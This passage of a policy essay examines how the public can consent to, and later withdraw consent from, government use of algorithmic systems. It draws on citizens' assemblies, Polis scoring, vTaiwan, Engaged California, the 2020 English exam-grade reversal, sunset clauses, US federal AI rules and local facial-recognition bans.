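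A better reply is that people already defer to elected politicians, who often know little about what they approve. Australia's ministers approved Robodebt based on a paper that left out the scheme's central calculation, and five days of hostile questions from a jury might well have exposed the omission. Lafont can answer that voters know roughly what politicians stand for and can vote them out. That is true, but elections give voters little control over one piece of software among the thousands of things a government does.

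People who defer to an assembly can also scrutinise it. The organisers of the British juries published the experts' slides, the scenarios and the jurors' own reports, so an outsider could check what jurors heard. Few people will do this themselves, but journalists and campaigners can do it for them. Tang has also described plans to hold an open online stage before a face-to-face assembly, so that people without a seat can help set the agenda.

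The most direct answer to Lafont's objection is to follow the assembly with a public vote, because the objection is much weaker when everyone has the final say. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country change its near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed the following year. But voters plainly did not feel obliged to defer to assemblies. In 2024, they rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, although the government had changed some of the wording.

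An assembly could also improve the question put to voters in a referendum. Californians had to vote on cash bail and risk scores together, and an assembly that had studied both would probably have noticed that they were separate issues. But no country will hold a referendum on every fraud model, and most voters would not have heard the evidence.

### An assembly for the whole world

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposes using assemblies on a much larger scale. The process would start with a quick worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, followed by live online discussions. Local and national assemblies would come next, combined with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier results. She compares the outcome to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce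 but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

Landemore concedes that the quick consultation might be unrepresentative and would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a reasonable defence of starting imperfectly, but it does not mean that the women who lived under those constitutions in the meantime had agreed to them.

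A month later she and Tang proposed an assembly with a narrower job. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that the most advanced AI was developing too fast. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the companies and their governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each would prefer a share of the stag, but any hunter who doubts the others will chase a hare instead, and the stag escapes. Similarly, a company might prefer a slower and safer pace for everyone but race ahead because it expects its rivals to.

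On this view, the companies need assurance more than coercion. Someone all sides trust has to verify that each is keeping to the agreed pace. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access, but Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival government would be reassured by evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk limits. They want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

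The argument depends on the American and Chinese governments both preferring a shared, safe slowdown to winning the race. If either would rather win, a report from a trusted assembly will not change its mind. The assembly would also rely on evaluators for its facts, since its members could not inspect a model themselves. And both governments might believe its report without anyone having given its members the right to decide for the rest of humanity.

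*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly suggests that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. An assembly could also set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency. For DWP's advances model, an assembly could decide how many honest claimants the department may delay for each fraud it finds, but it should not have to work out why the model refers too many people aged 55 to 65.

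### From advice to a binding decision

Most of these assemblies could only advise. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much power an authority has handed over, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority alone | DWP choosing the fairness test for its own model |
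| 1 | The authority, after hearing a recommendation | The British juries; Taiwan's assembly |
| 2 | The assembly, unless the authority amends or vetoes the result by a procedure set in advance | None of the assemblies above |
| 3 | The assembly or the voters, with no veto | Ireland's referendums, but not the assemblies before them |
| 4 | As at level 3, and a set condition triggers the process automatically | Hypothetical: a binding assembly for every new fraud model |
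| 5 | A democratic system that also decides when and how to hold such processes | Hypothetical: a permanent citizens' body that sets its own agenda |

The scale measures formal power, which can differ from influence. Taiwan's legislature could have ignored the country's assembly, so the assembly belongs at level 1 even though its ideas became law. An assembly that researchers organise on their own may not even reach level 1, because no authority has agreed to listen. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes one example, the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, which was a research team's project. Landemore's global assembly would also be at about level 1, because governments could ignore its conclusions if they accepted the damage to their reputation.

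A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving power to a poorly designed process can bind an authority to a bad decision. They would first check, among other things, whether the members are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can follow what happened, and whether the authority can carry out the result. The British juries would have been a poor choice for level 3, because their vote, based on invented accuracy figures, would have committed the health service to unexplained diagnoses.

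The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make assemblies a regular part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation, where Ovadya works. In July 2026 it published a white paper, along with recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Locally, it wants community decisions about AI to be "informed by everyone who they affect". This is a demand for level 1, which officials can meet by hearing people's views and then carrying on, as Amsterdam's officials did with the Participation Council.

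Level 2 looks like the best fit for a system such as DWP's. An assembly of 100 or more, with extra seats for claimants, would learn the actual error rates of the model and of the staff it replaces, and could reject the system. Its decision would take effect unless Parliament voted to overturn it and gave reasons. This answers much of Lafont's objection, because people who disagreed with the assembly could press their representatives to overrule it and vote against those who refused. The assembly would do the studying that most voters and legislators have no time for, but it would not consent on everyone's behalf, because its decision would stand only as long as Parliament left it in place.

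## Can online deliberation platforms gather consent from large numbers?

An assembly of 100 people leaves out almost everyone. An online deliberation platform, software through which many people propose, rate and discuss statements on a public question, has no fixed number of places. Taiwan used one to work out how to regulate Uber, and in 2026 California opened one on AI to all its residents.

No minister can respond to thousands of comments one by one, so somebody has to condense them. How the comments are condensed affects which opinions people appear to agree on.

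### How Polis finds agreement

The best-known platform is Polis, an open-source program. An organiser poses a question and usually adds a few opening statements. Participants write short statements of their own, and Polis shows them other people's one at a time. They can agree or disagree with each one, or pass, but cannot reply, which leaves little room for quarrels.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, which *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls a "will matrix". Polis sorts people who tend to vote alike into a few groups. It uses only their votes, so it doesn't need to know who is a taxi driver or a benefit claimant. It then ranks statements by their support across all the groups. This assumes that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise disagree endorse it, which Revel and Pénigaud call the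 bridging hypothesis.

For each group, Polis calculates

(1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

and multiplies the results together to get the group-informed consensus score. The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from counting for too much. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement and she agreed, the group contributes 2/3 instead of a perfect 1.

Suppose 100 people discuss DWP's model for checking benefit advances. Polis finds a group of 80 who mostly trust the department and a group of 20 who mostly do not. Everyone votes on two statements.

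| Statement | Agree, of 80 | Agree, of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the model as it is" | 76 | 2 | 78 | 77/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| "Keep the model, but pay everyone within a day" | 48 | 12 | 60 | 49/82 × 13/22 ≈ 0.35 |

Keeping the model as it is has 18 more supporters but scores little more than a third as high, because the smaller group rejects it. This scoring gives a minority far more influence than an ordinary vote would, which could have helped the Dutch parents, who were too few to outvote everyone else.

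Polis protects a minority only if its members vote distinctively enough to form a group. If 40 of 1,000 participants claim benefits but agree with the others about most things, Polis may scatter them across several groups, where their objections to the model would hardly affect the score. To learn what claimants think, an organiser has to ask participants whether they claim benefits and count the claimants' votes separately.

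The score also favors vague statements. "Fraud checks should be fair" would probably score higher than both statements in the table, but it would permit almost any model. A government also can't pick a score that amounts to consent, because the score depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 60% support in every group scores about 0.36 with two groups and about 0.22 with three, although the same share of people agree.

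### Why Taiwan stopped using its platform

In 2014, Taiwanese students occupied their parliament for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. Later that year a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to create a way for the public to debate new laws. The process they created, vTaiwan, combined Polis with livestreamed meetings between officials, companies and other interested people.

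In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Participants first split into one group that favoured Uber and another that sided with the taxi industry, then began writing statements that might appeal to both. About 95% came to agree that the government should use the dispute to push taxi companies towards Uber's quality of service. Officials took the points of agreement into a meeting with Uber and the taxi associations, and the government used many of those points in new rules. Uber still fought with regulators. It suspended its service for two months in 2017 because of heavy fines, then returned in partnership with licensed car rental companies.

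vTaiwan's organisers reported that 26 national issues had gone through the process by 2018 and that about 80% of them had led to government action. The organisers did the counting themselves, however, and "action" can mean much less than a new law. A topic also generally went ahead only if a ministry had agreed to take part, so the process mostly avoided questions that officials did not want to discuss.

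Use of vTaiwan declined after 2018. No law required ministries to bring questions to it or act on the answers, so it depended on sympathetic ministers. Ministries could end the public's role in it without an announcement by no longer bringing it questions. Volunteers ran vTaiwan in their spare time, and the pandemic disrupted their regular meetings. The government had also built its own platform, Join, where a petition with 5,000 signatures gets an official reply.

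### What California asked about AI

California's programme, Engaged California, began as a pilot after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, when thousands of residents helped produce 19 recommendations on recovery. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened it to the whole state. The California Governor's Office (2026) said it gave "every resident a seat at the table" in shaping AI policy.

California residents first answered an online questionnaire about AI and work, open from 7 May to 2 July (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). They could also suggest what the government should do. The state then held live online discussions in small groups meant to reflect the workforce (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). It planned to choose the members by lottery, but only from questionnaire participants who had expressed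 interest (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*).

Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part. That is a lot of people to listen to, but only about one in 11,000 Californian adults.

The state published its report on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Individual participants asked for bias tests before companies release models and for more openness about data centres. Legislators can use these results to guide their priorities, but none of the three themes amounts to approval or rejection of a particular system.

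The state could have asked about automated systems it was already using. In June, while the questionnaire was open, officials disclosed that state agencies were using six high-risk ones, a year after reporting none, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). These include systems that estimate whether prisoners may reoffend and systems that screen unemployment claims for fraud, HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools* reports. The questionnaire asked about AI's effects on people's work and on the economy, so answering it did not mean consenting to fraud checks on unemployment claims.

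Residents would probably have had opinions about such systems. Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026) cites a survey by the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, in which 92% of respondents wanted to hold governments at all levels accountable for using AI safely and responsibly.

### Who chooses the question

California has since made the programme permanent from January 2027. Under the new law (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026), the leader of either house of the legislature or the Secretary of Government Operations can choose a topic, but residents cannot. The law bars outside organisations that help fund the programme from choosing topics or joining the discussions, which matters when the subject is AI because technology companies could help fund it.

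The organiser of a consultation still has a lot of control after choosing the subject. During the Yellow Vest protests in France in 2019, the government and the protesters each ran a national consultation on software from the same company. Rymon (2025) describes the differences in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*. The government's version offered four themes and a restrictive questionnaire, with no way to debate proposals or see which were popular. The protesters' version had eight themes, let people debate and vote on one another's proposals, and displayed the rankings. A popular demand that the government disliked would have been much harder to find on the government's site than on the protesters'.

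The results in California are not binding. The Governor's Office said they would "help inform" work under an executive order on AI, and Engaged California promises to review contributions for their potential to inform change. The new law keeps this arrangement for future topics but requires a yearly report to the legislature on what participants recommended, whether the state did it, and whether it helped. Officials can still ignore a recommendation, but the legislature will be able to see that the state did not act on it. vTaiwan never had such a reporting requirement, and one would have been useful to Amsterdam's Participation Council.

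### A machine that drafts the compromise

Polis can rank only the statements that people write, and there may be no good compromise among them. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried using a language model to write one. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate, and reported the experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024).

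Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. Another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used those rankings to simulate an election. Participants then rated the leading statements and criticised the winner. The system wrote revised versions, and the participants chose between them.

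The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. An online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results.

A 56% preference is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. But the machine used a language model from 2022, and current models write much better, so the comparison probably understates what such a system could do now. The more lasting limitation is that the machine worked only with the opinions people gave it and did not check facts or teach anyone about the subject. A group that misunderstood how DWP's model worked could have reached a well-written agreement based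 on that mistake.

Governments have since used language models for the less ambitious task of sorting comments. Colin Megill, one of Polis's founders, has said that moderating its conversations is laborious and the results are hard to digest. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built software to summarise them. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the area's future, and Jigsaw's software sorted roughly 4,000 ideas. California also used a language model on the comments it received about AI.

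### An AI that helps to authorise AI

According to Government Technology, state staff could ask the model questions about Californians' comments on AI, such as which themes were emerging. The model also helped to sort and combine the comments for the final report.

Using AI to summarise public views on AI is circular. People asked whether to trust AI with public decisions may well say no. If an AI then summarises their answers, the government has to trust it to report their distrust accurately. A model that softened objections, or merged "never use this" with "use this carefully", could make a refusal look like conditional approval. A company that sells AI to governments might also supply the model that summarises the public's opinion of it.

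Human officials can do the same thing. Amsterdam's staff treated a clear refusal as a request for improvements without using a language model. A summary therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because it was made with AI, but somebody has to be able to check it without relying on another AI.

If each person's answers take two minutes to read, one official could read all the answers from 2,700 participants in 90 hours. A million participants' answers would take over 33,000 hours, but reviewers could read a random sample and compare their own labels with the model's. If the model misread one objection in 20, checking 100 randomly chosen objections would almost certainly reveal at least one mistake. The reviewers would have to sample from the original comments, because the model's summary would not include objections it had left out.

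California took some useful precautions in an earlier round with state employees. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI*, researchers wrote the categories before the model applied them, dropped rankings the data could not support, and recorded their instructions to the model. Outsiders could also rerun such an analysis with a different model if the state published the comments with names removed.

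The circularity is much harder to avoid when AI predicts opinions that people have not expressed. The Habermas Machine used predicted rankings to narrow down the drafts, but people still voted on the results. Revel and Pénigaud cite a proposal to simulate entire citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI with human values. Even an accurate prediction that people would agree to something does not show that they have agreed to it.

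Revel, who works at Meta, and Pénigaud, a political theorist at Yale, think that AI summaries can help a public understand itself, but that governments should use them as guidance, not as binding decisions. They argue that no single collective will exists for software to discover, because every method of measuring opinion relies on assumptions about what counts as representative. In the invented Polis vote, for example, two reasonable ways of summarizing the same 100 people's opinions give different results. A simple count of supporters puts "Keep the model as it is" first, while the consensus score puts the statement about paying everyone within a day first.

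They also warn that officials may use such summaries to justify choices they have already made. Making the results advisory does not prevent this and may make it easier, since officials can quote the findings they like and ignore the rest. But binding results would give real power to whoever turned up and whoever designed the summary. Requiring officials to answer every major objection in public would avoid both problems better than either binding or purely advisory results.

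### Why more participants do not help

A large turnout can still be misleading if the participants don't represent the public. Suppose 60% of adults support a fraud-detection model, but its opponents are three times as likely to join a discussion about it. Two-thirds of the participants will then oppose the model, whether 300 people join or 300,000. Adding people to a randomly selected assembly makes its majority more reliable, but when participants select themselves, a larger number makes the wrong result look more convincing without correcting it.

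California collected participants' age, gender, race and ethnicity, so it could check whether some groups were missing. But this data cannot correct for differences in opinion between the people in each group who volunteered and those who did not. A lottery among the volunteers does not help much either, since people who never saw the questionnaire had no chance of being selected.

Some participants may not be real. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose California branch helps to develop Engaged California, warns that AI can "manufacture the appearance of citizen voice" and that the case for such programmes fails if people cannot trust the contributions. A language model can write thousands of comments that sound different, which makes fake participants harder to spot than the copied letters used in older campaigns.

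Polis's protection for small groups also lets manipulators lower a proposal's score more by joining a small group than a large one. Suppose 30 fake participants copy the voting habits of the 20 people who distrust DWP, then reject the proposal to pay everyone within a day. Polis would probably place them in that group, where support would now be 12 out of 50, and the proposal's score would fall from 0.35 to 0.15. If they joined the larger group instead, the score would fall only to 0.26.

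Checking identities would make this harder, but it could also keep away the people whose objections matter most. A claimant may not want to criticise a fraud check under her real name on a website run by the government that pays her benefits. An independent body could verify participants and keep their names from the department, but claimants would have to trust that body.

### Where a platform is useful

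A platform cannot authorise a system, because its participants have no right to decide for people who did not take part. It also informs participants poorly. Voting on dozens of one-sentence statements exposes them to other opinions, but does not give them the system's error rates or a chance to question the officials who chose its threshold. Agreement is voluntary only in that nobody has to log in, since a claimant who votes against a fraud model is still subject to it.

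Platforms are much better at separating issues that a ballot would combine. On Polis, "end cash bail" and "let courts use risk scores" would have been two statements, and Californians could have agreed with one without agreeing with the other. Legislators could then have seen how much support each had before drafting SB 10.

Officials can also use a platform to find objections they have missed. Self-selection does little harm here because an objection can be correct without majority support. One claimant might point out that a model treats a shared bank account as suspicious, although many people share an account with a parent who needs help with bills. If nobody else among 10,000 participants has that problem, most will pass on her statement and Polis will rank it near the bottom, so officials who read only the points of consensus will not see it.

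## How can consent be withdrawn?

A fault that officials miss at the start, such as a penalty for sharing a bank account with a parent, may become obvious only once a system is running. Somebody then needs the power to stop the system. Politicians or voters can end it on the public's behalf, a court or regulator can end it, or one person can ask for a human decision while the system keeps running for everyone else.

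| | Who can start it | What happens | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public ends a system | Ministers, legislators, councillors or, in some places, voters | They repeal the authority, let it lapse or tell the agency to stop | Four days for England's exam grades; 20 months for Smart Check, counting from the Participation Council's letter |
| A court or regulator ends it | Someone with the right to sue, or an official who can order a stop | A ruling removes the legal basis, or the agency must switch off a system that breaks a rule | Six years after the SyRI law took effect; up to a year under US federal rules |
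| One person gets a human decision | The person affected, if she knows about the system | A member of staff reconsiders her case | EU data protection law gives an organisation a month to respond, or three in complex cases |

A court can stop a system only if it breaks the law, so it cannot help a public that has changed its mind about a lawful one. Politicians can stop either kind, but they may not want to. Australia's government stopped using income averaging only after two welfare recipients had taken it to court.

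### Four days in August

In 2020 the pandemic closed England's schools and ministers cancelled the summer exams. Schools instead sent in the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades, partly according to each school's past results, to keep national results similar to those of earlier years. On 13 August, students received their A-level results, which decide university places. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the schools' grades (Whittaker, 2020, *A-level results 2020*).

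Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the problem to MPs three weeks later, in evidence published as the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, in a normal year about 200 of them will have a bad day and get a B. The algorithm in effect had to choose those 200 without an exam, although all 1,000 could reasonably call themselves A students. Taylor said the fundamental mistake was "to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the ...".

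At about three on Saturday afternoon, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, a route that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had announced. He phoned that evening to say the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at around ten that night, and by Sunday evening it had decided that only the schools' grades were acceptable. The government confirmed the change on Monday in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, and let students keep the algorithm's grade if it was higher.

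Nobody had to win a vote or a lawsuit to get Ofqual's algorithmic grades withdrawn. By law, Ofqual's grades must command public confidence. Most agencies have no such duty, so they can keep using a system that the public has stopped accepting.

The reversal took days, while ending Robodebt took years. The main reason was probably that schools had submitted their own grades by 12 June, so a replacement already existed. To replace an averaged Robodebt figure, officials would have needed a person's actual earnings for each fortnight, sometimes from years before. Students also got their results on the same morning, so journalists could quickly find those whose grades made no sense. Robodebt's letters went out week by week to people who did not know one another, and some must have assumed the mistake was theirs.

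Money, urgency and sympathy also mattered. Raising grades cost the Treasury little, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up expected savings and refunding debts. University places had to be settled quickly, and people sympathize more with a teenager who misses one than with someone accused of claiming too much in benefits.

The speed of the reversal also caused problems. Whieldon (2020) reported in *Top results at A-level almost double under new system* that the share of A-level entries awarded the top grade, A*, rose from 7.7% in 2019 to 14.3% in 2020. One MP on the committee said he was getting more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results. Some came from students who thought their school had marked them down. They could appeal only if they could show something like bias.

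### End dates and automatic stops

England's ministers improvised, but a legislature can plan for withdrawal when it first approves a system. It can, for example, include a sunset clause, which ends the authority to use the system on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Suppose one chamber of a parliament wants to keep a fraud model and the other wants to end it. A sunset clause would end the model's use on the set date, whereas an open-ended authority would let it continue until both chambers agreed to repeal it.

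Legislators may still renew an expiring power out of habit. The US Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020. An end date is more useful if the agency has to publish error rates a few months before the vote, because legislators then have new evidence to discuss.

A suspension trigger allows consent to be withdrawn between votes. The legislature sets a maximum error rate, an independent body measures the rate regularly, and the agency must stop using the system if the rate exceeds the maximum. The stop should be automatic because officials tend to excuse their own systems' failures. DWP, for example, kept using its advances model after the model failed the department's own fairness test.

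The sample size matters as much as the error limit. Suppose a large benefits agency uses a model to flag people, and 75% of its flags are normally wrong. The law suspends the model if more than 80% of the flags in a month's random sample are wrong.

| | 100 cases a month | 400 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a needless suspension in any month | 10% | Under 1% |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 72% | 9% |
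| Chance of catching a rise to 85% in its first month | 89% | Over 99% |

With the smaller sample, the agency would suspend an unchanged model in most years, and legislators would soon scrap the rule. The agency would also have to check some people the model did not flag. Otherwise it could stay under the limit by flagging only the most obvious cases and missing most of the errors.

### What American agencies must switch off

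The US federal government has a rule on when agencies should stop using an AI system, but it sets no numerical threshold. The rule is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies on the president's behalf. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, have humans oversee it and, where appropriate, offer people an appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or safely stop using the system. They must also have a plan for stopping when a system is not performing "at an appropriate level", which the agencies define themselves.

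An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, so a waiver works a little like a sunset clause. The memo sets no end date for the AI systems themselves, although the council of officials who coordinate them closes after five years unless OMB extends it.

The rule has at least remained in place under a new president. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Biden and Trump versions to the same decade of advocacy. When a commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI, OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act and other authorities supported the rule. But the public cannot enforce it, because the current memo creates no rights for anyone outside government.

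FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the federal deadline for managing AI risks (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every AI use that fell short of the requirements. Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact uses and reported on the 90 it kept. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security, whose agents use an app that identifies people from photographs, had published no update.

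Relabelling is the bigger weakness. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden policy, told the outlet that this is very hard to judge when software informs a human, and that asking whether the AI is part of the decision at all would be easier. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general told it to classify its AI uses better, according to Bracken (2026) in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

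### Asking for a human

Whether an individual can refuse an automated decision also depends on how much humans are involved in it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Governments can write such laws, so the right is weakest against the state.

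Britain inherited Article 22 but has replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, though stricter conditions apply if they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. These safeguards help her after the decision but do not let her refuse it beforehand. The police and other authorities making decisions for law enforcement purposes can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human reconsiders the case.

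The safeguards apply only if a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". An employee decides each request for a DWP advance, so a claimant whom the model picks out probably has no right to the safeguards. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether a certain kind of involvement counts as meaningful. This gives the government some power to decide when its own departments owe people a human review. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations already apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

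A human review is worth having only if the reviewer can see what the software relied on and has the authority to change the result. An agency could show this by publishing how many people asked for a review and how many decisions changed. If reviewers keep correcting the same mistake, officials should suspend the system instead of waiting for each victim to ask for a review.

### A city that loosened its own rules

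The public can also give back a power it has taken away. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition and required approval for other surveillance technology. Daily Journal's *How Proposition E reduces oversight of the San Francisco Police Department* explains that the police had to justify each new tool and submit a policy on its use to the elected Board of Supervisors, which heard from the public and then voted. About two dozen other American cities followed San Francisco's example, according to a news report reposted by HITB.

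In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened these rules by a certified vote of 120,529 to 102,288, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. The legal text in the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024) lets police use a new surveillance technology for at least a year before the supervisors may disapprove the policy governing its use. Drones and new public safety cameras no longer need the supervisors' approval.

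Proposition E's effect on the ban on facial recognition is less clear. According to the official ballot description, police could install cameras "including those with facial recognition technology", as Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* reports. But a lawyer for the ACLU of Northern California, which opposed the measure, said the ban would stay in place. Voters on both sides could have misunderstood what they were deciding.

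The vote to relax the rules was as legitimate as the supervisors' vote to impose them. The change to the default is more worrying. If the supervisors do nothing, a new tool now stays in use, whereas before 2024 it stayed out of use. A member of the mayor's staff called the first year a "pilot period", but by the end of it the police will have trained officers and perhaps signed contracts, which will make the tool harder to refuse.

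Proposition E also made its chapter on police policy difficult to undo. The supervisors need at least eight votes to amend it until 1 January 2027, when a simple majority will be enough. In July 2026 the supervisors were due to consider another reduction in oversight, according to *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026). In September the city kept its Flock cameras, which read licence plates, but tightened the rules on them, as KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions* reports.

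### Systems that outlast the order to stop

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020, after its police admitted hiding their use of it from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group. Two years later, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request it when investigating violent crime, POLICE Magazine (2022) reported. The new law did not allow live surveillance. But from early 2023, officers secretly received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network. At least 34 arrests followed, and the police department reported none of them to the council, although the law required it to, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

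The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, but state police and federal agencies kept receiving them, as Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports. Emails described in Stanley (2026), *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, show that city officers were still sending photos to the network's operator in November 2025. Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigns against the technology, but the emails came from the police through records requests. The network has no contract with the police, so the city had none to cancel. The council never approved the wider use, because the member who proposed it withdrew the ordinance in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

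More often, an agency would obey an order to stop but would find it hard to do so. The people who used to do the work may have left or forgotten how. The department would have needed about 52 times as many reviewers as before to review files by hand at Robodebt's pace. Wuttke and colleagues add that outside vendors and standardised tools often constrain how governments delegate, which weakens governments' control from the start. Michigan was still waiting to replace MiDAS eight years after it ended computer-only fraud findings.

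Scores can also remain in use after the system that produced them is shut down. Another agency may still have a copy of a fraud flag in its own records without knowing that the model behind it is no longer used. If a department trains a new model on past refusals, the old model's selection of people to check will influence the new one.

Ending a system protects future claimants but does nothing for people whose cases it has already decided, such as someone still repaying a false debt. Britain's new safeguards do not apply to decisions made before February 2026. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people need a credible second look, with remedies that correct both the individual result and the rule behind it. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could correct only the individual result.

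### What to keep ready, and what it costs

A fraud model is fairly cheap to pause because an agency can check people at random instead. If the invented benefits agency spreads its 1,000 investigations over a year, each month of random checks would miss about 17 errors that the model would have found, worth roughly £8,300 at £500 each. A legislature can compare that figure with the harm the pause is meant to prevent.

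A tool that sets entitlements is harder to pause, because every applicant still needs an answer. Suppose a care agency assesses 20,000 people a year, and deciding a case by hand takes staff two hours longer than using the tool. Deciding every case by hand would take 40,000 extra hours a year, the work of about 25 full-time staff. The agency could instead decide a random 5% by hand, which would take 2,000 extra hours, or a little more than one full-time job. This would keep the manual process working and let the agency compare the tool's mistakes with those of staff. But the agency would still need a list of trained people it could call on if the tool stopped.

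The agency has to settle its exit terms before it signs a contract, while the supplier still wants the business. It needs the right to leave early at a known price, take its data and past scores in a form other software can read, and get help during the changeover. Suppliers will charge for these terms. OMB only tells agencies to consider terms that prevent lock-in, though a companion memo requires contracts to allow regular monitoring, as the National Law Review explains.

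To reopen old cases, officials need to know which version of the software assessed each person, what data it used, what score it produced and what happened next. Keeping those records for years creates a privacy risk, so the agency should restrict access to them and use them only for reviews and audits. The reviews would cost more than the record-keeping. Reviewing 40,000 cases at half an hour each, about as many cases as Michigan reviewed, would occupy 12 or 13 people for a year. Officials should find the affected people themselves, because many will not know they have grounds for a challenge.

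### Would public services become unstable?

A service that changes with every vote or bad headline would be hard to run and to rely on. The exam reversal gives this objection some support. Some students taking other qualifications had to wait for their results while awarding organisations checked that the change had not left them worse off, according to *Information for students about GCSEs, AS and A levels and other qualifications* (2020). *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading models in all four UK nations, raises the concern that fear of a backlash will put public bodies off using models at all. It quotes the education secretary's promise for the following year to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

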